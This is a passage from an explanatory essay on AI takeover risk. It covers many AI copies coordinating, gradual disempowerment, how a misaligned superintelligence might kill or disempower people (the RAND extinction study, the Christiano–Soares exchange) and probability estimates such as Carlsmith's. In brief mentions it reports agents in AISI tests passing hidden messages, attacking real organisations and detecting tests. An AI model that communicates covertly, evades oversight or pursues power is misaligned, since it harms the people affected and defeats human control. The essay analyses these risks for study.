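The evidence so far favours Hanson on whether one project pulls far ahead of the rest. The testing firm Artificial Analysis put Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first on its overall index in late October 2026. Three weeks later, when Google released its next model, the firm ranked it third, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The best Chinese models, whose weights anyone can download, are some months behind. At the doubling time of 3.6 months that METR found, a company with a three-month lead would have models that could complete tasks about 1.8 times as long as its rivals' could.

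Ideas leak much as Hanson described. Researchers change employers, the companies buy chips from the same few suppliers, and anyone can study a rival's product by using it. But public rankings leave out models that companies have not released, so the gap between companies may be larger than they show. A company also has more reason to keep its methods secret as AI contributes more to its research. Anthropic has already withheld evidence about the acceleration of its own research to avoid helping other developers.

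Close competition makes it less likely that one company's system will have no equals, but it does not ensure that any of the systems will defend people. If every laboratory trains its systems in much the same way, they may all have the same faults.

### Many machines instead of one

The argument in Karnofsky's 2022 essay, which likened AIs to a hostile population on another planet, does not depend on a superintelligence or a single machine. Training a model takes far more computing than running one copy of it, so Karnofsky estimated that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same amount of computing to run several hundred million copies for about a year. For example, if training takes 10³⁰ operations and each copy needs 10¹⁴ per second, that amount could run about 300 million copies for a year.

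The number is smaller for a model closer to those of today. Suppose training takes 5 × 10²⁶ operations and producing one word takes 2 × 10¹¹. The same amount of computing would produce 2.5 × 10¹⁵ words, enough for a workforce of about eight million copies, each writing ten words a second for a year.

The copies would have to work together against people. Karnofsky thought this plausible, since copies of one model could all have the same dangerous aims. Whether they would cooperate depends on the aim. Copies that all aim to make more paperclips can work together, but copies that each aim for a high score of their own would compete. They would also have to coordinate without their owners noticing. Agents left each other messages in the AISI tests and found a hidden channel at OpenAI, so some can communicate in ways their developers did not intend. This happened during exercises, and nothing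 suggests that the agents shared a plan against people in general.

Kaj Sotala, a Finnish researcher who had summarized the debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky, argued in 2018 that a machine could cause a catastrophe without being able to dominate the world. It would need only what he called a major strategic advantage, enough to endanger human society and kill at least ten million people. A machine might gain this advantage through one dangerous skill, such as designing diseases, breaking into computers or manipulating people, or people might gradually hand over control. Sotala called his scenarios disjunctive because any one of them would be enough, even if others were blocked. A machine might also attack before it was sure of winning if it expected people to shut it down or a rival to overtake it.

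A system could meet Sotala's lower threshold more easily, but the resulting catastrophe would be smaller. Ten million deaths would be about one person in 800, which, in Bostrom's terms, humanity could endure. A major strategic advantage therefore leads to the original argument's conclusion only if the attack leaves people too weak to resist what comes next.

### Losing influence without a takeover

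In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe a permanent loss of control in which no machine has to attack or deceive anyone. They argue that economies, states and cultures have served people reasonably well partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, institutions that keep relying on people will fall behind those that don't. People would lose their wages and much of their bargaining power, and governments that get their revenue from AI companies would have less reason to listen to voters. Each change would make the others worse, because companies with more money can also influence laws and public opinion.

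Countries that depend on oil income are a rough comparison. Several of their governments rely little on taxes and give citizens little say. Norway, however, was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so strong institutions can survive a source of income that needs few workers. But no country has yet had an economy that needs almost no human labour.

One objection is that people would notice the process and vote to stop it while they still could, especially if faithful AI advisers warned them. Kulveit and colleagues answer that AI systems can serve their individual users well while society as a whole drifts away from what people want, because whoever slows down first loses out to competitors. Fishermen can overfish a lake in the same way, even though each understands what is happening. The answer is convincing where nobody can enforce a common rule. States do enforce many rules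 that companies dislike within their own borders, including bans on child labour, but they find this much harder across borders.

This version turns the fourth premise into a claim about coordination. For a long time, people could reverse the process if they acted together. No opponent overpowers them, and they lose that ability only when they no longer control the money, police and armies they would need.

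### Separate services

Drexler, whose ideas about nanotechnology had shaped the early argument, rejected that argument's picture of AI in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He expected developers to build many AI services, each for a limited task such as translating a text, designing a circuit or testing a program. Together these services could do whatever a superintelligence could, including improve AI, without any single system that pursued long-term goals of its own. People could ask several systems for competing plans and have others look for faults in them. A system that went wrong would then face others just as capable.

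Critics replied that customers would want agents, because a system that waits for a person at every step is slower than one that does the whole job. They were largely right. In 2026 companies sell agents that do software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

A second difficulty is that most of today's services run on a small number of models. If a programming service and the service that checks its work use the same model, they may overlook the same mistakes, or cooperate when their owner wanted one to check the other. Drexler anticipated the danger of collusion and recommended using systems that differ in their training, information and tasks. People could still do this, but competition gives them little reason to pay for the variety.

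### Intelligence and power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that people who warn about superintelligence confuse intelligence with power, the ability to change one's surroundings. Like Davis, they deny that power simply follows from intelligence. They attribute human power largely to technology. AI adds to that technology, so a rogue machine would face people equipped with AI.

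Narayanan and Kapoor expected AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations have to change how they work and are cautious where mistakes are dangerous. They also predicted that AI would not be much better than trained people at forecasting political events or persuading people to act against their own interests. If they are right, AI could gain only a fairly small advantage over people in strategy and persuasion, two of the abilities in Bostrom's account of a takeover.

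A simulation in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) supports part of their case. It compares agents that have to find productive actions by testing hypotheses. When the remaining tasks were easy, even an agent that chose at random soon succeeded, and superintelligence made the work only 1.8 times as fast. Intelligence brought a large gain only when there were many hypotheses and the results were noisy, but under those conditions an agent also needs many experiments, which take time in the physical world. This counts against a breakthrough that is both very fast and out of everyone else's reach. It is less reassuring about easy breakthroughs, which many machines or people could make.

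Scott Alexander and members of the AI Futures Project replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in 2025 that people adopt AI much faster than official procedures allow. Professionals were already using chatbots at work, with or without approval, though that is still far from giving AI control of a power grid. A more serious problem, which Alexander saw in the story of Sable, is that owners may hand a machine power because this makes them money. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend safeguards such as limited permissions and close monitoring, but these protect people only where somebody uses them properly. In July 2026, even AISI, whose job is to study such dangers, had nobody watching its agents as they worked.

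### Defence without a central guard

In *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, Peterson, Miller and Duettmann look for ways to make the world hard to conquer without putting one authority in charge of its defence. They regard civilization, made up of people and machines, as already a superintelligence, far more intelligent than any individual. To protect it, they would start with secure computers. Most of the necessary techniques, such as giving each program access only to what it needs, have existed since the 1960s and 1970s. For physical dangers, they propose a network of machines that monitor activity and each other. The network would reveal information to people only when somebody crossed a line agreed in advance, and would act at once against any machine that broke the rules.

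Peterson and colleagues think the biggest obstacle is getting anyone to adopt secure systems. Software worth trillions of dollars rests on insecure foundations, and after a major attack organisations tend to put more effort into familiar methods that do not work. The researchers hope that secure systems can develop alongside the old ones and gradually replace them, as personal computers replaced mainframes. AI that rewrites and checks software could speed this up, but it would have to do so before equally capable attackers arrived.

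Their monitoring network would also have what they call an effective monopoly of force. By Bostrom's broad definition it would be a singleton, even though no single person or machine would run it. It could stop a hostile machine that no state could stop alone. But if all the watchers had the same flaw, nothing outside the network would be strong enough to correct it.

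## Why human beings might not survive

The fifth premise is that if a machine with faulty goals gains control of the world's resources and nobody can stop it, people will die or permanently lose control of their future. Many supporters of the argument treat this as obvious, but critics dispute it, and some people who fear a takeover doubt that it would kill everyone.

### Flawed superintelligence in two of Bostrom's classes

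Bostrom's four classes of existential disaster differ in who is left afterwards and what kind of world they live in. A superintelligence could cause any of them.

| Class | What happens | How a superintelligence could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Bang | Intelligent life from Earth suddenly dies out | It turns the solar system into a calculator |
| Crunch | People live on but never reach posthumanity | It wrecks industrial civilization, which never recovers |
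| Shriek | A posthuman world realizes very little of what was possible and desirable | It takes over and carries out its faulty goals |
| Whimper | A posthuman civilization slowly loses what people value | Competition favours minds that care only about spreading |

The examples for the bang and the shriek are Bostrom's. The other two apply his general points about collapse and evolutionary competition to machines. He thought crunches were much less likely than bangs, and gave shrieks a substantial probability.

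He listed flawed superintelligence twice because a mistaken goal can have very different results. A machine whose goal requires all the matter it can reach leaves nobody alive. One whose goal is to keep people content in some fixed way might look after them for ever, but they would realize almost none of their potential.

The line between bangs and shrieks is not entirely clear. In a bang, intelligent life from Earth goes extinct, but a superintelligence that outlived humanity would itself be an intelligence from Earth. Bostrom seems to have noticed this problem, since he wrote in a footnote that a machine holding humanity back indefinitely would be a shriek unless the machine was too limited to count as a form of posthumanity. By that reasoning, the calculator story could be a shriek even though no humans survive. Either way, it meets his definition of an existential disaster.

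Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, use plainer categories: extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment.

### Death as a side effect

In most versions of the argument, people die because the machine uses resources they need. Almost any final goal gives it a reason to gather more resources, a tendency called instrumental convergence. Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking in 2025 that when machines do this without caring about us, "we tend to die as a side effect". He had set out the reasoning in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), which quotes Yudkowsky's remark that "you are made of atoms which it can use for something else".

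Soares suggested that the machine might burn the biosphere for energy. It would gain very little, because living things contain about 550 billion tonnes of carbon, and burning them all would release roughly 2 × 10²² joules, which the Sun gives off in about 50 microseconds. Soares answered that an indifferent machine would take the biosphere's energy as well as the Sun's, as long as the biosphere yielded more energy than collecting it used. The Earth would freeze anyway if the machine enclosed the Sun in a Dyson sphere, a shell of solar collectors.

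Ordinary industrial growth could kill people much sooner. Humanity now uses about 20 trillion watts of power. At 6,000 times that level, industry would give off as much heat as the Earth absorbs from sunlight, and a simple heat-balance calculation gives an average surface temperature near 70 °C, compared with 15 °C today. Reaching that level would take between 12 and 13 doublings, or about a year if machine-run industry doubles every month. Christiano, replying to Soares, also thought industrial by-products were a more plausible danger than a Dyson sphere.

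Posner wrote, in a passage that MIRI reprints, that human beings might become "the twenty-first century's chimpanzees". The comparison fits best if a superintelligence kills people as a side effect of pursuing other goals, because people never set out to exterminate chimpanzees. They cleared forests for farms and timber, hunted for meat and spread diseases, and perhaps 170,000 to 300,000 chimpanzees now remain in the wild. Chimpanzees survive partly because some people care enough to protect them, so their history is better evidence that a weaker species loses control of its future than that it dies out.

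Soares used horses to make a similar point. The United States had over 20 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million by 1960, after cars and tractors had replaced them. People keep the remaining animals largely because they like horses, and Soares doubted that anyone knows how to build a machine that is fond of people in that way.

### Removing people who might interfere

A machine might also kill people deliberately, to keep them from causing trouble. Soares argued that people who had built one superintelligence could build another that could rival the first. He thought killing everyone would be easier for the machine than indefinitely monitoring people who were trying to evade it.

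Christiano found this motive most plausible for a fairly weak machine, which might have no other way to win a conflict or might carry out threats to make people back down. A very powerful machine could make itself safe from people with much less than a trillionth of its resources. Another participant in the discussion argued that even guarding each person with several superintelligences would take few resources compared with keeping that person alive.

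If Christiano is right, a more powerful machine is less likely to kill people deliberately, because they are less of a threat to it, but more likely to kill them accidentally, because it can build more industry. A machine that had only just won might be dangerous for both reasons, since people would still be a threat to it while it was expanding as fast as it could.

### When the systems people depend on fail

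People could die without any weapon being used if power, water and food supplies stopped. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) includes a huge cyberattack on infrastructure among the ways experts fear AI could kill people. RAND, an American research institute, describes a scenario in which AI controls robots, drones and the systems that run water and power supplies.

Around 1800, farmers fed about a billion people without electricity or factory-made fertilizer. That is about an eighth of today's population, so a lasting worldwide loss of both could kill billions. It would be unlikely to kill everyone, because many people still live by small-scale farming, herding or fishing.

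A superintelligence that caused a collapse through computer networks would probably stop working before human beings died out. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which maps the reasoning on both sides of the debate about AI risk, includes the argument that AI cannot maintain itself without human infrastructure, so a collapse would destroy the AI and leave some people alive. This argument is convincing as long as machines depend on human labour, as they do in 2026, but a machine that understood this dependence would have good reason to wait until robots could replace people.

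A collapse could still be an existential disaster if the survivors never recovered. Bostrom pointed out that people have already used up many of the easily reached resources that a primitive society would need to rebuild. But surviving books and machines would give it knowledge that the first industrial societies lacked.

### RAND's attempt to find a way to kill everyone

*Extinction of the human species* explains why human extinction would be hard to bring about. A catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone in every environment where people live and leave any survivors unable to feed themselves or reproduce, even though people can learn about the threat and respond.

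In May 2025 RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which examined whether AI could cause human extinction. Michael Vermeer, its lead author, described the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, then looked for a counterexample. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to, and they did not count the collapse of society as extinction.

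They examined nuclear war, pathogens and changes to the climate.

**Nuclear weapons.** AI might cause a nuclear war if a government gave it a role in launch decisions, if it deceived the people who make them, or if it broke into the systems that control the weapons. But RAND thought some people would probably survive even if all the world's warheads, more than 12,000 of them, exploded. The fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland.

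**Pathogens.** A disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer estimated that a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. RAND thought that engineered pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone they reached. The main obstacle was that some communities would isolate themselves, so the AI would have to find and kill them separately. RAND could not say whether this was a likely route to extinction, but did not rule it out.

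Survival would be a little harder than it looks from the figure of 800,000, because the survivors would be scattered. One survivor in 10,000 means two in a town of 20,000, and a few thousand people could revive the species only if they found each other and could grow food. An isolated community that escaped the disease would have a much better chance.

RAND judged that faster warming from carbon dioxide would not cause extinction, since people could move towards the poles. Some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the mass of plastic that people make each year, could make the whole Earth uninhabitable. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), RAND called this a true extinction threat and a possible refutation of its hypothesis,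 but found it unclear how AI would be instrumental in it. An AI would have to hide an industry almost as large as the plastics industry, along with its effects on the atmosphere.

RAND concluded that an AI would fail unless it had all of the following:

- the aim of causing human extinction
- control of the physical systems involved, such as chemical plants
- the ability to persuade or deceive people and avoid detection
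- the ability to keep running without people to maintain it

Vermeer thought it plausible that somebody might build an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally. RAND also noted that an attacker could combine several methods, so no single method had to kill everyone, and that a small surviving population would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster.

### What the RAND study leaves out

RAND's first requirement, an intention to kill, does not fit the machine in the original argument. Bostrom's calculator-building machine does not aim to kill anyone, and neither does a machine whose factories overheat the planet. Vermeer wrote that none of his team's scenarios could happen by accident, which is believable for the three they studied. Uncontrolled industrial growth is a different route to extinction and requires no such intention.

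The study also covers only dangers that experts already understand. This makes its estimates much easier to check than stories about molecular nanotechnology, but a superintelligence might invent something that is not on the list. The study's standard for extinction is strict enough to exclude the disease that leaves 800,000 survivors. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) would include that disease, because it counts events that kill "all or almost all humans".

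The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, objected in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025) that conquerors rarely begin by killing everyone. The Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly one in every 8,000 of the country's inhabitants. A machine that gained control in this way could kill people later, by any method and at any speed.

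After taking control of the Netherlands, the occupiers murdered about three quarters of the country's Jews. This supports the point, because they could not have done so before they were in control. But the Dutch surrendered to an army that was already in their country, so the example does little to show how a machine without an army would get people to surrender. RAND's findings are therefore most useful for judging a machine that tries to exterminate people while they can still resist. They offer little reassurance about a machine that has already won, which is the case the fifth premise covers.

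### The price of a little sunlight

A machine that had already taken control could leave people alone and lose very little. The Earth intercepts only about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light, so a machine that collected all the rest would give up less than a billionth of the Sun's energy by letting sunlight reach the Earth.

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), Yudkowsky accepted this figure but denied that it gives a superintelligence a reason to spare people. The same fraction of the fortune of Bernard Arnault, a French billionaire with 170 billion dollars, is 77 dollars, and Arnault does not send that sum to everyone who would like it. Yudkowsky argued that a machine would likewise give up even a small share of its resources only if it wanted the result. He added that if a machine did want people to live, the size of the solar system would hardly matter,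 because 800 billion watts, a small fraction of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, would be enough to power every human body.

People might try to pay for their sunlight instead. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) models a selfish machine, stronger than humanity, that must choose between trading with people and stealing from them. It trades if people can credibly punish theft. Even if they cannot, it takes only part of what they produce, because they would produce less if it took everything. People can do better by threatening to make only what they need to survive, which would leave nothing to steal and can lead a patient machine to pay in advance. Their position gets worse as they lose the ability to punish the machine or to leave.

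The model assumes that people produce something the machine wants. Yudkowsky objects that the machine might get more from their land and sunlight than from their work. David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage shows that a less productive country can still gain from trade, but it does not guarantee that a worker's output will cover the cost of keeping the worker alive. Horses could still pull carts after 1915, but many were slaughtered because their work was no longer worth the cost of their feed.

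The world has about 2,000 square metres of cropland per person. A solar farm of that size could power about 20 AI chips of the kind sold in 2024, which together perform about 2 × 10¹⁶ operations per second. That is well within Bostrom's range of estimates for a human brain. If machines came to use computing power as efficiently as brains do, human labour could soon be worth less than the land needed to feed the worker. Trade might protect people during a takeover, while the machine still needed them, but it gives little reason to expect them to survive long afterwards.

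### Christiano's exchange with Soares

Christiano thought Soares had ignored how little a machine would lose by sparing humanity. He estimated that killing humanity would gain a machine between a billionth and a trillionth of its eventual resources, mostly by avoiding delay. The expansion of the universe carries galaxies out of reach over something like ten billion years, so a year's delay loses around one ten-billionth of what a machine could ever collect. Christiano guessed that keeping the Earth habitable would slow a machine's growth by closer to a month than a year.

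Sparing humanity would take so few resources that a very slight preference for human survival would be enough. A trillionth of the world economy is about 100 dollars a year, and Christiano pointed out that people spend far more than that on protecting nature, treating fictional characters well and respecting gods they do not believe in. He saw many ways a machine might come to care a little about the civilization that created it. He also thought it might spare people as part of a bargain with other civilizations that wanted them to live.

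He still put the chance that a takeover would involve billions of deaths at about 50 percent, mainly because of conflict. If two equally large groups of machines each double every month, and one stops growing for a month to protect people, its share of the total falls from a half to a third. A delay that would hardly affect a machine without rivals could therefore seriously weaken the position of one with rivals. Competition between AI systems makes it less likely that one machine takes over, but it could make a takeover deadlier if it happens.

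Soares replied that he had not thought much about the question and had meant only to explain why a completely indifferent machine would kill us. He did not expect long fights over resources, because he thought a single AI would quickly gain a decisive advantage. He thought it moderately likely that a machine would care slightly about something resembling people, but expected it to build an improved imitation rather than keep the originals. He suggested that people who wanted to preserve nature might also change it deeply, for example to end the suffering of wild animals. He admitted that humanity might get a small future on a spare asteroid or in an alien zoo.

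His point about imitations is the best reply to Christiano. A machine with a slight concern for human happiness could replace us with beings that are easier to please. Christiano's argument requires the machine to care about the people who already exist. One participant thought this likely for a machine trained on human culture, which is full of rules about leaving others alone. Current models learn such rules, but Mythos 5 did not always follow them in the AISI tests. Yudkowsky and Soares still hold that AI is unlikely to care about us "even a small amount", as they write in the *Resources for Chapter 5* of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

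Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, tried to quantify the disagreement in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), which he called low-effort and very speculative. If misaligned AIs took over, he expected about half of all living people to die and put the chance of human extinction at 25 percent. Of those 25 percentage points, he attributed about 15 to industrial expansion, 5 to the takeover itself, and 4 to AIs with the goal of killing people or changing them beyond recognition.

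These estimates depend mostly on his guess that in 85 percent of cases the AIs would have at least a small motive to keep people alive. A reader who accepted the structure of his reasoning put that figure at 10 to 15 percent, which would make extinction the usual result. Nobody can measure the figure, because it concerns the values of machines that do not exist yet. It is reasonable to believe that a takeover could kill everyone, but the arguments do not justify near certainty that it would.

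### Survival without control

In Greenblatt's other 75 percent of outcomes, people would survive, but the machines would hold effectively all power and use nearly all of the resources for their own purposes. Most of these futures would still be existential disasters under Bostrom's definition, which covers a permanent and drastic loss of potential as well as extinction. The same is true if people lose control through gradual disempowerment, without being attacked.

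Other writers also group extinction with disempowerment. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) uses "takeover catastrophe" to mean extinction, humanity's loss of control over its future, or a loss of rights that keeps people from flourishing. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) quotes a survey of AI researchers in which a single question covered "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", so researchers who expected different outcomes could give the same answer.

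A participant in the exchange between Christiano and Soares objected that this can mislead people, because most care much more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. He argued that if everyone's death is far from certain, predicting it to win support is deceptive, as it would be for climate activists to claim that missing an emissions target will soon kill everyone. Soares agreed that it would be wrong to say "humanity will die" if he meant that people would be confined to the solar system, but he did mean death, and he thought confinement unlikely.

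Joshua Schuster and Derek Woods argued in *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of their book *Calamity Theory* (2021), that the definition itself was too narrow because it excluded genocide and slavery, which Bostrom called terminal for their victims but not for humanity. They also thought it turned a posthuman future from a possibility into an obligation, so that humanity would have failed if it simply remained human.

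The definition has strange consequences. A war that killed seven billion people would be endurable if the survivors rebuilt, but ten billion people living happily for ever under a machine's protection could be an existential disaster if they never became posthuman. Bostrom himself noticed another problem, which he left unsolved. If a desirable future has to include the people alive today, even a smooth transition to a posthuman world eighty years later would be a major existential risk, because most of those people would have died by then.

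A person who doesn't want to become posthuman can still fear a permanent takeover by a superintelligence. People living under it could not correct its mistakes, replace it or leave, and they would live only as long as its goals allowed. Nobody could help them if it treated them badly. If it reliably treated them well, whether the takeover was still a disaster would depend on how much self-government and a larger future are worth, and people disagree about both.

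## How probable the disaster is, and what the authors wanted done

The best-known early estimates of the danger to humanity covered all threats together, including AI, engineered diseases, nuclear war and nanotechnology. Estimates for AI alone came later, as did most of the arguments about how to calculate them.

### The early numbers

Bostrom, in *The Future of Humanity*, an article from 2009, collected the estimates from the few serious works on the subject.

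| Writer | Event | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leslie, 1996 | Humanity dies out | Five centuries | 30% |
| Bostrom, 2002 | Any existential disaster | Not stated | At least 25% |
| Rees, 2003 | Present civilization does not survive | Until 2100 | About 50% |

These figures are hard to compare. If the danger were the same in every century, Leslie's 30 percent would be about 7 percent per century. Rees was writing about civilization in its present form, so a collapse from which people later recovered would count for him but not for Leslie. Bostrom's 25 percent was a minimum for all existential disasters together, including those that leave people alive, and he thought the best estimate might be considerably higher. The sentence in his 2002 paper has no time limit, but his 2009 summary of it adds "in this century".

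Leslie relied partly on the Doomsday argument, which treats each of us as a random draw from all the people who will ever live. About 100 billion people have been born so far. Being born at this point would be ordinary if humanity will total 200 billion people, but extremely early if it will total 200 trillion. The argument therefore multiplies the odds of the smaller total relative to the larger by a thousand. Philosophers still dispute this reasoning. It would apply equally if computers had never been invented, so that part of Leslie's estimate is not evidence about machines.

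Bostrom suspected publication bias too, since people who consider the threats severe are more likely to write books about them.

Even physicists struggle to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened. Parson (2007), in *The Big One*, a review of Posner's book, describes the fear that a particle accelerator might create a "strangelet", a speck of matter that converts everything it touches. Physicists at the Brookhaven laboratory calculated an upper limit of 1 in 500,000 per year. Under other assumptions, the limit was 1 in 50,000 or 1 in 500 billion, a ten-million-fold range. The physicists knew that cosmic rays have struck the Moon for billions of years without destroying it, but there is no comparable record for superintelligence.

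In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord gave one of the first widely quoted figures for AI alone. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a hundred years at 1 in 10 from badly aligned AI and 1 in 6 from all risks combined. Both figures were his considered judgements rather than the results of a formula.

### Carlsmith's six factors

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022, first released in 2021), Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, divided the question into six statements and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones were true. The statements concern what he called APS systems, which outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as hacking, persuasion or research. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from having power over people.

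| By 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of those in use seek power and do over a trillion dollars of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until practically everyone has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
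| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

An APS system does not have to be a superintelligence, and Carlsmith did not assume a fast takeoff or a single winner. His list has no separate statement about computer networks, but hacking, stealing money and obtaining computers are among the ways the fifth statement might come true.

The third and fifth factors leave the most room for disagreement. If each were 80 percent instead of 40, the result would be about 20 percent. Carlsmith got results from about 1 to 40 percent when he used low and high values, and his central estimate varied between 1 and 10 percent with his mood. He also worried that most of the people he discussed the subject with were already concerned about it.

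In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10 percent, in a short note that did not explain the change. Progress in AI could by itself account for a rise of that size. A reader who thinks the AI agents of 2026 show the first two statements to be true can multiply the probabilities of the other four, which gives 9.9 percent. But the early arrival of such AI may also make those four more likely. Carlsmith had pointed out that fifty years is a long time to learn how to control an AI's objectives, and developers would have had far less.

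Part of his optimism came from "warning shots", harmful behavior in weaker systems that people would notice and correct. The attacks on real organizations during the AISI tests in July 2026 fit that description. Carlsmith doubted such warnings would be enough. A developer who penalizes lying may only teach a model to avoid lies that get detected. More capable systems are also better at predicting what people will notice, so the warnings could stop while the problem remained. And some companies might go ahead even if everyone understood the danger.

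*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) listed claims similar to Carlsmith's, but added that some systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use. This addition matters when interpreting recent tests, because newer models more often detect that they are being tested.

### Many steps and detailed stories

Soares thought 5 percent was far too low. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* he put his own numbers into a shorter version of the argument, which Carlsmith had included in an appendix.

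| By 2070 | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| APS systems become possible and affordable | 65% | 85% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than attractive unsafe ones | 35% | 95% |
| Unsafe ones in use cause an existential catastrophe | 20% | 95% |
| All three | 5% | 77% |

Soares and Carlsmith disagree mainly about how hard it is to make AI systems safe and whether unsafe ones would overpower humanity, so a better forecast of when AI will arrive would do little to narrow this gap. Soares's first figure, for timing, is only 1.3 times Carlsmith's, while his second is 2.7 times and his third almost five times as high. He thought a machine could overpower everyone with little besides very good thinking, because it could design deadly nanomachines and hire people over the Internet to do the physical work. He also thought nobody was close to understanding AI systems well enough to make one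 reliably defer to people. Carlsmith replied that stories of a takeover become harder to tell without nanotechnology, biotechnology and almost unlimited hacking.

Soares also mentioned the multiple-stage fallacy, a problem with the method. People hesitate to call anything 95 percent certain. If ten steps each have a true probability of 95 percent, the chance that all ten happen is 60 percent, but someone who cautiously writes 80 percent for each gets 11 percent.

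A related mistake is to forget that one failure makes the next more likely. Suppose that making AI safe is equally likely to be hard or easy, and that three safeguards each fail 90 percent of the time if it is hard and 10 percent if it is easy. Each safeguard then has a 50 percent chance of failing. Multiplying those three chances gives 12.5 percent, but the real chance that all three fail is 36.5 percent.

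Neither example shows that multiplying is wrong. Carlsmith estimated the probability of each statement assuming the earlier ones were true, and if he did this well, the product is right for the scenario he described. He listed these dangers himself. He also noted that a catastrophe could happen without all six statements being true, and said he would add a percentage point or two for that. His three-step version gave the same 5 percent as the six-step one, but he admitted that this was a weak check because he was already used to thinking in six steps when he wrote it.

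People can also overestimate the probability of a long chain of events because it makes a convincing story. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about the following year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that US-Soviet relations would be suspended. The second group's estimate was about three times as high, although the second event includes the first and so cannot be more likely. The story of a machine that escapes, orders proteins and builds nanomachines can lead people into the same error, and writing down a probability for each step is one of the few ways to guard against it.

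*Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* explains that Carlsmith's argument requires six conditions to hold together, while in Soares's general view any one of several conditions could cause the catastrophe. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out that Soares's approach can mislead in the opposite direction, by making the estimated risk too high. Someone who lists twenty ways to die and gives each a few percent will reach an alarming total without good evidence for any of them.

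### Fault trees

Engineers combine both structures in a fault tree, which starts from a failure and works backwards to its causes. An AND gate joins causes that must all occur, and an OR gate joins causes any one of which is enough. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), the nuclear industry developed the method to study how whole systems fail.

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew a fault tree for a machine that improves itself until it can dominate the world. Six conditions must all hold:

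- Self-improvement can produce a superintelligence.
- People build an AI capable of it.
- Containment fails.
- People fail to give the machine safe goals.
- The machine does not make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters it from acting on unsafe goals.

The tree has many OR gates lower down. Efforts to give the machine safe goals can fail because nobody really tries, because the theory is wrong, because of a coding error, because an adversary interferes, or for some other reason. If each of these five causes had an independent 10 percent chance of occurring, the efforts would fail 41 percent of the time, and removing one cause would lower this only to 34 percent. By contrast, halving the probability of any of the six main conditions halves the risk of the catastrophe, provided the other five stay the same. A fault tree can therefore help people decide where to work even if they disagree about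 the numbers.

Choosing between "and" and "or" gates takes judgement. Barrett and Baum wrote that containment fails if limits on the takeoff fail or if people cannot contain the finished superintelligence. But in the next sentence they described a machine that takes off and that people then fail to contain, which implies "and". If each failure has an independent 50 percent chance, the chance that containment fails is 75 percent with an "or" gate and 25 percent with an "and" gate. Elsewhere in the tree they labelled two gates "AND/OR?" because they did not know which was correct.

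They gave no probabilities because they thought many of the values were highly uncertain and would take a great deal of research to estimate. In the model, they also assumed that losing control to a superintelligence is not a catastrophe in itself. Ten years later, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* reported that analyses of catastrophic AI risk were still difficult to use directly for decisions such as which safeguards to prioritize or how much risk to accept.

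### Surveys and tournaments

Researchers have also asked large groups of people how probable the disaster is. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed people who had published at leading AI conferences in 2016, 2022 and 2023. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which experts debated with superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events a few months or years ahead.

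| Who answered | Event | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 352 AI researchers, 2016 | The long-run effect of advanced AI is "extremely bad", for example extinction | 5% |
| 738 AI researchers, 2022 | The same | 5% |
| 2,778 AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment | 5% |
| The same survey, differently worded | Failure to control AI causes it | 10% |
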